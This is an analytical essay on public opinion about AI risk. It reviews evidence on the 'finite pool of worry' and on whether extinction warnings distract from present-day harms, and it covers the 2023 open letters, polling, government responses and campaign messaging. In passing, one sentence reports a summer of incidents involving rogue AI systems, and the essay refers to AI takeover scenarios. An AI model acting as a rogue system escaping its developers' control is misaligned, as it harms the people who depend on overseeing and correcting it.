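The idea began with research on private misfortunes. In 1991, Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer asked people whether they would rather have two bad things happen on the same day or on different days. People usually wanted to spread out large losses. Linville and Fischer suggested that people have limited emotional resources for absorbing bad news, and that these take time to recover. The Association for Psychological Science credits them with the phrase "finite pool of worry", which Elke Weber, a psychologist who studies decisions about the climate, applied to global warming. In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, Weber (2006) warned that frightening people about global warming could make them less concerned about other dangers. As an example, she cited the aftermath of 11 September 2001, when growing fear of terrorism seemed to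 reduce Americans' concern about the environment and civil liberties.

Her experimental evidence came from farmers in the Argentine Pampas, whom Hansen, Marx and Weber (2004) studied for *The Role of Climate Perceptions, Expectations, and Forecasts in Farmer Decision Making*. Fourteen farmers planned a season's planting on an imaginary farm and rated how worried they were about four things, from 0 to 10. They then received a forecast of a very dry spring and repeated the exercise. Their average ratings were:

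| Worry about | Before the forecast | After the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The political situation | 8.6 | 8.1 |
| Weather and climate | 7.5 | 8.4 |
| Prices of seed, fertiliser and other inputs | 4.7 | 6.5 |
| Crop prices at harvest | 8.1 | 8.3 |

Worry about politics fell by half a point, which was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Hansen and colleagues took the fall as a sign of a finite pool of worry, because the political situation on the imaginary farm had not changed. But worry about input prices rose by 1.8 points, a result Weber left out when she retold the experiment two years later. The four ratings together rose from 28.9 to 31.3, whereas a fixed pool would have kept the total constant.

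The farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about the climate, with a correlation of about −0.5. With 14 people, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.53 to be statistically significant. Since every farmer saw the forecast second, the experiment can't separate the forecast's effect from the effect of answering the same questions twice.

Researchers nonetheless used the hypothesis to explain why Americans became less concerned about climate change around the time of the 2008 financial crisis. *Lost in between crises* (Ekinci and Van Lange, 2023) cites surveys in which the share who called climate change a very serious problem fell from 47% in 2006 to 35% in 2009. Fear of losing a job or a home could have displaced that concern. But Matto Mildenberger and Anthony Leiserowitz argued in 2017 that changing signals from politicians were a better explanation. The recession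 and the political change came close together, so we cannot tell from a national trend which was responsible.

### The pandemic as a test

COVID-19 allowed a much better test. It arrived suddenly, for reasons unrelated to people's views on climate change, and several research teams had surveyed people shortly beforehand. If worry is finite, worry about climate change should have fallen in 2020, and fallen most among the people most worried about the virus.

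*Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020, the second time after three months of lockdown. Answers to three of four questions about how serious climate change is did not change significantly. On the fourth, about its seriousness for "you and your family", the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Respondents also became very slightly more convinced that climate change is real and that humans are causing it. Asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55% chose climate change and 33% COVID-19.

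Climate protests and wildfires between the two surveys could have raised concern about climate change and hidden a drop caused by the virus. However, Evensen and colleagues found no significant link between hearing of these events and a change in how serious people thought climate change was. A bigger weakness is that they asked whether climate change is real and serious, not how worried people felt, and someone can stop worrying about a threat they still believe is serious.

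Gregersen, Doran and colleagues (2022), in *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a 'finite pool of worry'*, compared 7,998 Norwegians' answers from January 2020 and January 2021 and found that worry about climate change had fallen slightly. The average among everyone who answered in each year, including those who took part only once, fell from 3.48 to 3.39 on a five-point scale. But among the 2,065 who also answered questions about catching the virus, those who worried about it had lost no more of their worry about the climate than the others had. In the second half of 2021, while the pandemic continued, Norwegians' worry about climate change reached a record high.

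Norway had few deaths, and Gregersen and colleagues point out that their respondents were not very worried about infection, so there was little new worry to displace concern about the climate. Germans did become more worried about their health and the economy. *Environmental preferences and COVID 19*, a 2023 analysis of a long-running household survey, found that their concern about the climate did not fall, and for a time it rose.

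None of these surveys measured how much people were thinking about the climate. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, measured attention and worry separately in the United States, Italy and China. They also tested a related hypothesis, the finite pool of attention, which holds that attention to one threat reduces attention to others, whether or not worry falls. As people paid more attention to COVID-19 and worried more about it, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it any less. This is evidence against the finite pool of worry, and one of the researchers was Weber, who had done the most to promote that idea. An earlier poster, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), had reported the same pattern for terrorism, based on surveys, tweets and news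 articles from six cities.

Attention to climate change also fell on social media. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, examined all the links Americans shared on Facebook and found that sharing of climate content fell by 80% in the spring of 2020. In Britain, Evensen and colleagues found the word "climate" in 0.145% of tweets in the year before the pandemic and in 0.064% during its first six months. People were raising the subject less than half as often, and the added tweets about covid explain little of the drop. Tweets containing "covid" were about 1.5% of the total, and adding that many to an otherwise unchanged stream would have lowered the climate share only to 0.143%.

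Two studies of Twitter support the original hypothesis about worry. Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh analysed nearly 19 million tweets from 2019 to 2021, according to Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change* (2022). When COVID-19 cases and deaths rose, people tweeted less about climate change, and their tweets on it expressed less fear and anger. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025) extends the analysis to nearly 24 million tweets and reports the same pattern after allowing for media coverage, hurricanes, wildfires and the 2020 election. The link was strongest in 2020 and weakened in each of the next two years.

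However, these studies used software that looks for emotional words, and the people tweeting about the climate may have changed. If anxious people switched to tweeting about hospitals while scientists and campaign groups kept tweeting about the climate, the average climate tweet would become calmer even if nobody felt less worried. Surveys that question the same people before and after avoid this problem, so they are better evidence about worry.

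Most of these findings fit together if attention is limited but worry is not. Time spent reading about a pandemic can't be spent reading about climate change. The worry that surveys measure is more like a standing opinion, which people can hold without spending time on it. A question about the single most important issue makes issues compete much as they do for attention, because each respondent can name only one. This may help explain why so few Americans named AI when Pew Research Center asked them such a question.

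Some evidence does suggest that one worry can displace another. Gregersen and colleagues cite a Japanese study which found that people became less anxious about global warming, and even about food additives, after the 2011 earthquake and nuclear accident. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people, cites evidence that worry about the climate falls during armed conflicts. Evensen and colleagues suggest that by 2020 climate change had become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry, which would make it unusually hard to displace. AI is a much newer worry, so a war or a recession might displace it more easily than the pandemic displaced climate change.

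### Worry can also spread

The opposite hypothesis, affect generalisation, is that worry about one threat makes people more worried about others. In a 1983 experiment by Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky, participants read a newspaper-style account of one person's death and then estimated how many people die from various causes. Their estimates rose even for causes unrelated to the story. Similarly, Sisco and colleagues found that when a person's worry about COVID-19 rose between surveys, their worry about climate change tended to rise too. Because the finding concerns changes within each person, it can't be explained by some people being worriers, but someone having a bad month may have rated everything as more worrying.

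In a May 2021 experiment, Ekinci and Van Lange had 402 UK adults read a text about either COVID-19 or the history of doors. The pandemic text made people more anxious but did not change their environmental behaviour or intentions. A second experiment found no effect on helping refugees either. People who felt closer to the pandemic did seem somewhat more willing to act on other problems, but the researchers had not randomly assigned that feeling, so these people may have differed in other ways. Frightening people about one threat therefore probably does little to increase or reduce what they do about an unrelated one.

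Attention to a problem in the news can also spread, at least to other problems that people connect with it. Sisco and colleagues found that as COVID-19 took up more of the news and of Twitter, climate change and terrorism received less attention, but unemployment and the economy received more, presumably because the pandemic was closing businesses. Extinction and biased hiring software are very different harms, but they involve the same technology and some of the same companies, so coverage of one could easily bring coverage of the other.

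### Does talk of extinction distract from present-day harms?

Many critics of AI safety advocacy think that talk of extinction draws attention away from AI's present harms. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* told readers to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, argues that a large enough disaster deserves attention even if it is improbable. That is a good reason to discuss extinction, but it doesn't show that the discussion leaves attention to other problems intact. *AI and the falling sky* argues that headlines about existential risk divert attention from sharing AI's risks and benefits fairly. It also points to a conflict of interest when technology leaders guide public debate about the ethics of their own products.

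*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the objection into steps. Critics say that talk of extinction increases hype and investment and gives technology executives a prominent place in the debate. For this to be a distraction, the hype or prominence must be real, talk of extinction must have caused it, and it must have taken something away from work on present-day harms. Talk of extinction may not have caused the investment, for example, because investors had plenty of other reasons to put money into AI after ChatGPT. The paper accepts that executives could distract from present-day harms by resisting regulation and offering to regulate themselves.

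Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether the public is distracted in this way. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Three groups each read five headlines and the opening text of the articles, on one topic per group: AI's existential threats, its immediate dangers or its benefits. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite all the headlines, which were based on real ones, in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results.

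Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. One question asked whether AI would cause the outcome or be capable of causing it ("capability"). The later experiments also asked how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The table shows how the headlines about existential threats changed the ratings. Running dozens of tests will produce some significant results by luck, so Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values to account for this. An adjusted value below 0.05 is significant by the usual standard.

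| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
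| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If talk of extinction crowded out other concerns about AI, the ratings of immediate harm should have fallen. Six of the seven estimates were increases, though only one was significant. The seventh was a fall of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed significance after the adjustment. Hoes and Gilardi ran the June experiment partly to check the earlier results, and there the same rating rose by 0.11. The unadjusted p-value for that rise was 0.45, which implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.18 to +0.40. The true effect is therefore unlikely to be a fall as large as the one in May.

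Participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms, such as biased decisions or lost jobs, than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms were more likely. But they rated the impact of the two as roughly equal. This may be another case of scope insensitivity, or a ten-point scale may leave too little room at the top to distinguish very bad harms from a catastrophe for humanity.

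The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines about extinction do not make people dismiss present-day harms. They are weaker evidence about the effect of years of coverage, because participants read five headlines and gave their ratings in the same survey. The three ratings measured beliefs about what AI can do, how likely it is to do it and how much it would matter, and people can hold such beliefs without feeling worried. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants about signing a petition for responsible AI development, but their article concentrates on the three ratings, which do not measure action.

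The experiments also did not test whether coverage of one risk displaces coverage of another, which is how a finite pool of attention would cause harm. In a newspaper, an article about extinction may take the place of one about deepfakes, so that readers never see the second article. In the experiments, the existential headlines replaced nothing, and participants then answered questions that explicitly mentioned immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi did not measure press space, funding or legislators' time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats their result as evidence against distraction in individuals but not in institutions. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes claimed only that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically reduce alertness to present problems.

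### People who put other threats first

Some people do give other problems as a reason for not prioritising AI. In 2023, most Americans agreed with a statement from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 Americans whether they agreed and why, then sorted the written answers of the 342 who disagreed into categories, with some answers in more than one.

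| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5.0% |

The 36% is about 123 people, or 11% of everyone in the survey. Their answers are also weak evidence for a finite pool of worry, because the statement invited a comparison. One respondent wrote of AI, "It's not nuclear war bad". A person can think that and still worry about AI or want governments to regulate it. But many people brought up climate change, which the statement does not mention, so it did not prompt all of the comparisons. Among respondents younger than the median age, 43.3% of those who disagreed said other priorities mattered more, compared with 27.8% among older respondents.

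Rethink Priorities warns that people may not know the real reasons for their opinions and may invent plausible ones when asked. If the stated reasons are genuine, advocates who compare AI with nuclear war convey the scale of the danger but also remind their audience of something they fear more. Researchers could test this by showing the statement to some people with the comparison and to others without it. The belief that AI is not a threat yet may have been easier to change, since it often rested on how limited AI was in 2023. One respondent, for example, said that Siri could not reliably take down a text message.

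### Scarce time in newspapers and legislatures

The distraction objection returned in September 2026, after the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX called for AI development to slow down. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) argued that talk of existential risk suits these executives whether or not they believe it, because it lets them avoid addressing harms that AI already causes. Lennard found the timing suspicious, since opposition to data centres was growing across party lines and schools were starting to ban AI from classrooms.

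Hoes and Gilardi's experiments hardly bear on this argument, because Lennard was writing about how companies behave, not what newspaper readers think. But opposition to data centres grew in the years after 2023, when executives and researchers were already warning about extinction, which counts against the claim that such warnings distract the public. Executives may well hope to distract people, but by Lennard's own account the public had not been distracted.

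Critics have a better case when it comes to legislatures. Legislators can worry about extinction and biased hiring software at the same time, but a committee has only so many days for hearings, and an aide who spends a month on one bill cannot spend it on another. Whether present-day harms lose out depends on where the time for extinction comes from. Suppose a committee spends 20 hours a year on AI, all of it on present-day harms, and warnings about extinction then lead it to give a quarter of its AI time to that subject. If the total stays at 20 hours, present-day harms lose 5 hours. If the warnings also raise the total to 30 hours, present-day harms get 22.5 hours, more than before. In general, if extinction takes a share *s* of the time, present-day harms lose nothing as long as the total grows by a factor of at least

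1 / (1 − *s*),

which for a quarter means growth of a third.

Nobody seems to have measured this growth, and events in 2023 give mixed evidence. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as safety tests for the most powerful models. At the British government's AI safety summit a few days later, three of the four discussions about risks dealt mainly with catastrophic dangers. Researchers could count the hearings, bills and grants on each subject before and after a burst of warnings, though they would have to allow for changes in AI itself.

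Some laws could help with both causes, such as those requiring independent testing and reports of serious incidents. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* notes that regulating current harms may also reduce existential risk. But a law that applied only to disasters with mass casualties would do nothing for a job applicant rejected by a biased program, and critics could fairly complain about the time legislators spent on it.

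## The open letters of 2023

For most of the field's history, AI safety advocates rarely sought newspaper coverage or legislators' time. They took jobs at AI companies, think tanks and government departments and tried to persuade the people around them, an approach that Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls the "inside game". *Introducing the Existential Risk Observatory* (Otto, 2021) announced a small Dutch foundation to inform the public about extinction risks, arguing that hardly anyone else was doing so.

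Advocates' failure to campaign for slowing AI down was partly deliberate. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists the usual reasons. Advocates had most influence over the most careful companies, and if only those slowed down, reckless companies or other countries would take the lead. Many advocates also had friends at AI companies and wanted to keep their goodwill. And since most AI professors were unconvinced, winning over the public seemed hopeless. Grace thought these reasons were weaker than they looked, because countries had already held back valuable technologies, such as human cloning and nuclear power, out of caution.

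Some advocates also worried that early warnings would seem like false alarms. If experts warned of extinction in 2023 and by 2028 AI had done nothing worse than spread fraud and put people out of work, the politicians who had listened would look foolish, perhaps just as the danger was becoming real. But OpenAI had released ChatGPT three weeks before Grace's essay came out, journalists now wanted to hear about AI, and within months advocates were campaigning in public.

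### A six-month pause

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter calling on every AI company to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter was dated eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. It said the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose one if companies didn't agree quickly. During the pause, companies and outside experts would write shared safety rules for independent auditors to enforce. The letter also called for longer-lasting measures, including a dedicated regulator, tracking of large pools of computing power, and legal liability for harm.

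The letter relied mainly on the authority of the people who signed it. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories in the first days, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the head of the AI company Stability AI. The total later reached 31,810. The signatories also pointed out that society had paused other dangerous technologies, such as human cloning. They cited OpenAI's own statement that developers might at some point need to limit the growth of the computing power they used, and responded "That point is now" to argue that the time had come.

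The letter's opening paragraphs raised propaganda, job losses and the replacement of humanity by nonhuman minds. This range gave readers with different concerns a reason to sign, but also gave critics more to dispute. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, whose paper on the dangers of language models is the first in the letter's references, publicly objected that it dwelt on imaginary future minds and ignored the people AI was already harming. After the letter leaked ahead of schedule, pranksters signed it as Xi Jinping and others. The organisers admitted in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that they had struggled to verify names, and added that not every genuine signatory agreed with the whole text.

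### One sentence about extinction

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, avoided most of these problems by publishing a single sentence. Its 22-word *Statement on AI Risk* asks for no particular policy. The signatories agree only that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Bill Gates, Democratic congressman Ted Lieu and climate campaigner Bill McKibben also signed. CAIS acknowledged in its *Statement on AI Extinction* that no Meta executive had signed.

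Each extra claim in an open letter can give someone a reason not to sign it, so keeping the statement short helped CAIS recruit people who disagreed about much else. The three chief executives who signed it had not signed the pause letter, which called on them to stop work. The statement committed them to no action, and they continued building more powerful systems after signing it.

CAIS wanted to make experts' worry common knowledge, so that each worried expert would know that others were worried and that everyone else knew it too. Until Hinton and Bengio signed, an AI researcher with private fears about extinction was much like the students in the smoke experiment.

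The comparison with nuclear war and pandemics conveyed the scale of the danger without a technical argument. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, the group's director, Dan Hendrycks, also used the comparison to argue that the problem was solvable, since countries had cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war. This appeal to efficacy appeared in the press release, not in the sentence that most people read. Rethink Priorities later found that the comparison put some people off.

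### How much agreement the statement won

Most Americans agreed with the statement when pollsters showed it to them. Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,407 US adults on 2 and 3 June 2023, a few days after CAIS published the statement, and estimated that 59% of the population agreed and 26% disagreed. The AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* reported 70% agreement in a July YouGov poll of 1,001 voters. The institute commissioned the poll and says it wants to shape public opinion as well as measure it.

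Foreign polls found less agreement but also less disagreement. In October 2023, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government agency, commissioned the *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*, which put nearly the same sentence to about 1,100 people in each of nine countries. Agreement ranged from 40% in Germany to 56% in South Korea, and no more than 13% disagreed in any country. The nine included the United States, where Rethink Priorities had found twice as much disagreement four months earlier. Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in so short a time. The two questionnaires probably differed in how easy they made it to give no opinion, since at least 31% of people in every country (100 − 56 − 13) neither agreed nor disagreed, compared with about 15% in the Rethink Priorities survey. Public First, a British polling firm, got a similar result in the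 UK, with 48% agreeing and 12% disagreeing.

People also tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads out, which psychologists call acquiescence. In an American experiment that Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser reported in 1981, about 60% of respondents agreed that individuals are more to blame for crime than social conditions are. When other respondents heard the reverse, that social conditions are more to blame, 57% agreed. The CAIS statement is especially easy to accept because it mentions no downside, and agreeing with it does not require giving up another priority. Rethink Priorities warned that people who agree with it may not support specific policies that would make AI a priority comparable to nuclear weapons.

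In early April 2023, YouGov found about 60% support for the pause, using questions that mentioned the letter and its signatories. Later that month, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 adults with more neutral wording and found about half in favour and a quarter against. The signatories' authority may explain some of the gap, though the samples also differed.

Survey results depend at least as much on who answers as on the wording. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people attending a Harvard talk about extinction from AI. Of the 89 who completed surveys both before and after the talk, 93% agreed with the CAIS sentence beforehand. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40% agreed with it.

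Estimates of the danger itself depend just as much on how the question is asked, so campaigners and sceptics could both cite accurate figures to support their case. When Rethink Priorities asked for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, the average answer was 26%, the median was 15%, and the most common was about 1%. In its earlier April survey, which offered verbal options and asked about shorter periods, 66% chose "not at all likely".

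The polls are still useful, since even the lowest figures show far more agreement than disagreement among the general public, and politicians who back safety measures are unlikely to face a strong public backlash. But the issue had little salience. AI Impacts, a research group that collects surveys on AI, found that fewer than 1% of people called AI the most important political issue.

### Whether the letters changed minds

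Even before the two letters, many Americans expressed concern about AI when pollsters asked. AI Impacts' *The public supports regulating AI for safety* reports that in a Monmouth University poll from early 2023, 55% of Americans thought AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence, up from 44% in 2015. Rethink Priorities asked about worry in mid-April and again in early June, before and after the CAIS statement. The chance that a random person from June was more worried than a random person from April was 52%, where 50% would mean no difference. In June, 68% still worried about AI in their daily lives "only a little bit" or not at all. However, the June survey took place only days after the statement, and the April survey took place too late to show what people thought before the pause letter.

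The Existential Risk Observatory has a better series of surveys, because it does not mention AI until after people have answered. Since 2022, it has asked samples of about 300 Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century, and counted how many mention AI. Its *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives the results.

| Date | Named AI without prompting |
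|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| Later in 2026 | 34% |

With samples this small, the margin of error on a change between two surveys is about five percentage points. The rise from 7% to 12% is barely large enough to be convincing, and it happened over a period that included both the pause letter and the months in which ChatGPT became famous. Over the next year, which included the CAIS statement and an international summit on AI safety, the share rose by three points, which could easily be chance. The large increases came in 2025 and 2026. The Observatory attributes the latest one to faster progress in AI and a summer of incidents involving rogue AI systems, not to any campaign.

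The Existential Risk Observatory also tested whether articles and videos about extinction can change minds. In its first study, it recruited 500 people in the United States and the Netherlands and divided them into ten groups of 50, each with its own article or video. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction this century, read or watched the item, and answered again. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Depending on the item, between 26% and 64% of participants also moved AI up their list of extinction threats or added it to the list.

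The Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News* repeated the exercise in April 2023 with 350 Americans and seven new items. A *Time* article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought a six-month pause far too little, raised the average estimate by 11 percentage points, more than any other item. Concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a 0-to-10 scale. An article in *The Economist* moved AI up the list for 52% of its readers, and two Fox News items did so for about 30%. The Observatory suggests that people respond more to outlets they trust. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak, because the gap between the best and worst of the seven items is 22 points and, with 50 people per item, the margin of error on the difference between two items is about 19.

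Neither study had a control group. Participants answered the same questions twice within minutes, before and after a warning about AI, and could easily guess which way the researchers expected their answers to move. The researchers also counted people who moved AI up their list but treated a move down as no effect, so even random changes would have made some participants seem more aware. Hoes and Gilardi used a control group, and their headlines about existential risk moved ratings much less, though five headlines are also a weaker warning than a whole article or video. The Observatory didn't check how long the changes lasted.

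Together with the polls, these results suggest that a news story about extinction can raise a reader's fears, at least briefly, but that the letters did not leave many more people thinking about the danger. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on mobilising the public, similarly concludes that the CAIS statement drew more attention than any other such effort, but finds little strong evidence of a further effect.

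### What companies and governments did

No leading AI company paused. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April 2023 that the company was not yet training GPT-5, but he did not present this as a response to the letter, which he criticised. In May, Google announced that it was already training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4. Musk had incorporated a new AI company, xAI, in the same month he signed the call for a pause. OpenAI did halt some of its training in 2026, but it did so because of trouble with its own models.

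Governments moved faster than usual. In June 2023, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that the UK would host a summit on AI safety. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute to test powerful models. On 30 October, President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and to share the results of their safety tests.

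Some of these measures resemble the requests in the pause letter, which called for tracking of large computing facilities and independent audits. But the British government had announced the taskforce that grew into its safety institute in mid-March, shortly before the letter came out. The White House had published principles for protecting people from harmful AI in October 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that fake images of himself and a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI had also alarmed the president. ChatGPT was spreading faster than almost any earlier product, and both governments would probably have acted on AI in 2023 even without an open letter.

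There is better evidence that the CAIS statement influenced what politicians talked about. The day after its release, Sunak said that people would be concerned by reports comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and assured them that the government was looking at the issue carefully. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the statement in her annual address to the European Parliament. Sunak quoted it in October, in a speech a few days before the summit. The quotations show that both leaders had at least noticed the statement, and their mention of extinction is hard to attribute to ChatGPT, which people mostly used for help with essays and emails.

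Even so, the statement was not the only influence on the British government. On 24 May, six days before CAIS published it, Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street, and the official account of the meeting already listed "existential threats" among the risks they discussed. In June he chose Ian Hogarth, an investor who had called in the *Financial Times* for a slowdown in the race to build "God-like AI", to run the British taskforce. Advocates were therefore still seeking influence through direct access to government, and they could now cite the statement when they did. It may well have made catastrophic risk a larger part of a response that was coming anyway.

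Much of the response did not last. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The following month, at a successor to the Bletchley summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety, and both the United States and Britain refused to sign the closing declaration. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The British institute has lasted best. Transformer notes that it recruited technical staff from leading AI companies and inspired similar institutes elsewhere, and it still tests new models. An organisation with expert staff and a budget is harder to undo than an order that the next president can revoke.

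### A wider coalition in 2025

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried again with a stronger demand. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that companies can do it safely and "strong public buy-in". A six-month pause would have ended by itself, but this ban would last until somebody showed that both conditions held.

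The institute also chose its signatories differently. Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak signed again, but so did people with no connection to AI and little in common with one another. *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers' call on AI* (Nolan, 2025) described a mixture of scientists, celebrities, policymakers and faith leaders. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* also listed Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had all signed the CAIS statement, did not sign this one. Such a list is weaker evidence that the danger is real, because many of the signatories have no expertise in AI, but it makes the issue harder to dismiss as belonging to one party.

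The institute's web pages have shown totals of 71,390 and 134,015 signatures, and even the lower total is more than twice the pause letter's. Critics complained that the text did not explain how a ban would work, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. The statement's first line calls for a "prohibition", but the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, had already described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures.

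The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 US adults shortly before the launch to show that the public agreed. The researchers first explained the key terms and asked participants to consider benefits and risks that many had probably never thought about. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever, and 73% wanted strong regulation. Only 5% wanted development to go as fast as possible. In Hardin's launch announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), the institute's president, Max Tegmark, turned this into the claim that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". But that 95% includes people who had no opinion and people who would accept superintelligence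 if companies built it a little more slowly.

The Future of Life Institute changed its method for a poll of 1,004 likely voters in February 2026. Respondents to the poll, reported in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), chose between opposing statements, so they could not simply agree with everything. More than eight in ten favoured human oversight of AI. The result still depends on how attractive the pollster makes the alternative, because few people will choose a future that sounds reckless.

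AI companies kept trying to build superintelligence. They had also ignored the proposed pause, which Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) described as "a call that Silicon Valley did not heed". No major government has adopted the ban. The Observatory's survey two months after the launch found that 24% of Americans named AI as an extinction threat without prompting, up nine points from its previous survey. That survey was 20 months earlier, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came after the statement. In *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, Otto concluded that majority support for regulation aimed specifically at extinction was still unlikely, although the institute's poll had apparently found such a majority that autumn.

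## The 2025 test of eighteen campaign messages

The day before the Future of Life Institute launched its statement on superintelligence, campaign researchers finished a survey suggesting that extinction was the wrong subject to campaign on. Two of them, Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala, work for the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that tries to interest the public in AI risks. The other two work for Blue State, a campaigning agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they argue that advocates should campaign on present-day harms instead of extinction, above all harms to jobs and children. They want rules that would make extinction less likely, but they think other subjects will win more public support for those rules. Later research supports their finding that extinction is an unpopular message, but casts doubt on their choice of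 jobs to replace it.

### Why extinction might put people off

Trippenbach and colleagues propose three psychological barriers: people avoid reminders of their own death (an idea from terror management theory), underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers they can't connect to their own lives.

Suppose a measure of AI's ability doubles every three months. Someone who expects every quarter to add as much as the first will predict that the measure reaches nine times its starting level after two years, but eight doublings bring it to 256 times that level. Trippenbach and colleagues think this error about growth is why *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, attracted press coverage but seemed unrealistic to the public.

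The point about personal connection comes from memory experiments, in which people remember words better after considering whether the words describe them. Nobody has such a connection to an AI takeover. However, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear war, alarmed American viewers even though nobody had lived through one. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that people knew the pictures of Hiroshima and that millions still remembered bombed cities from the Second World War.

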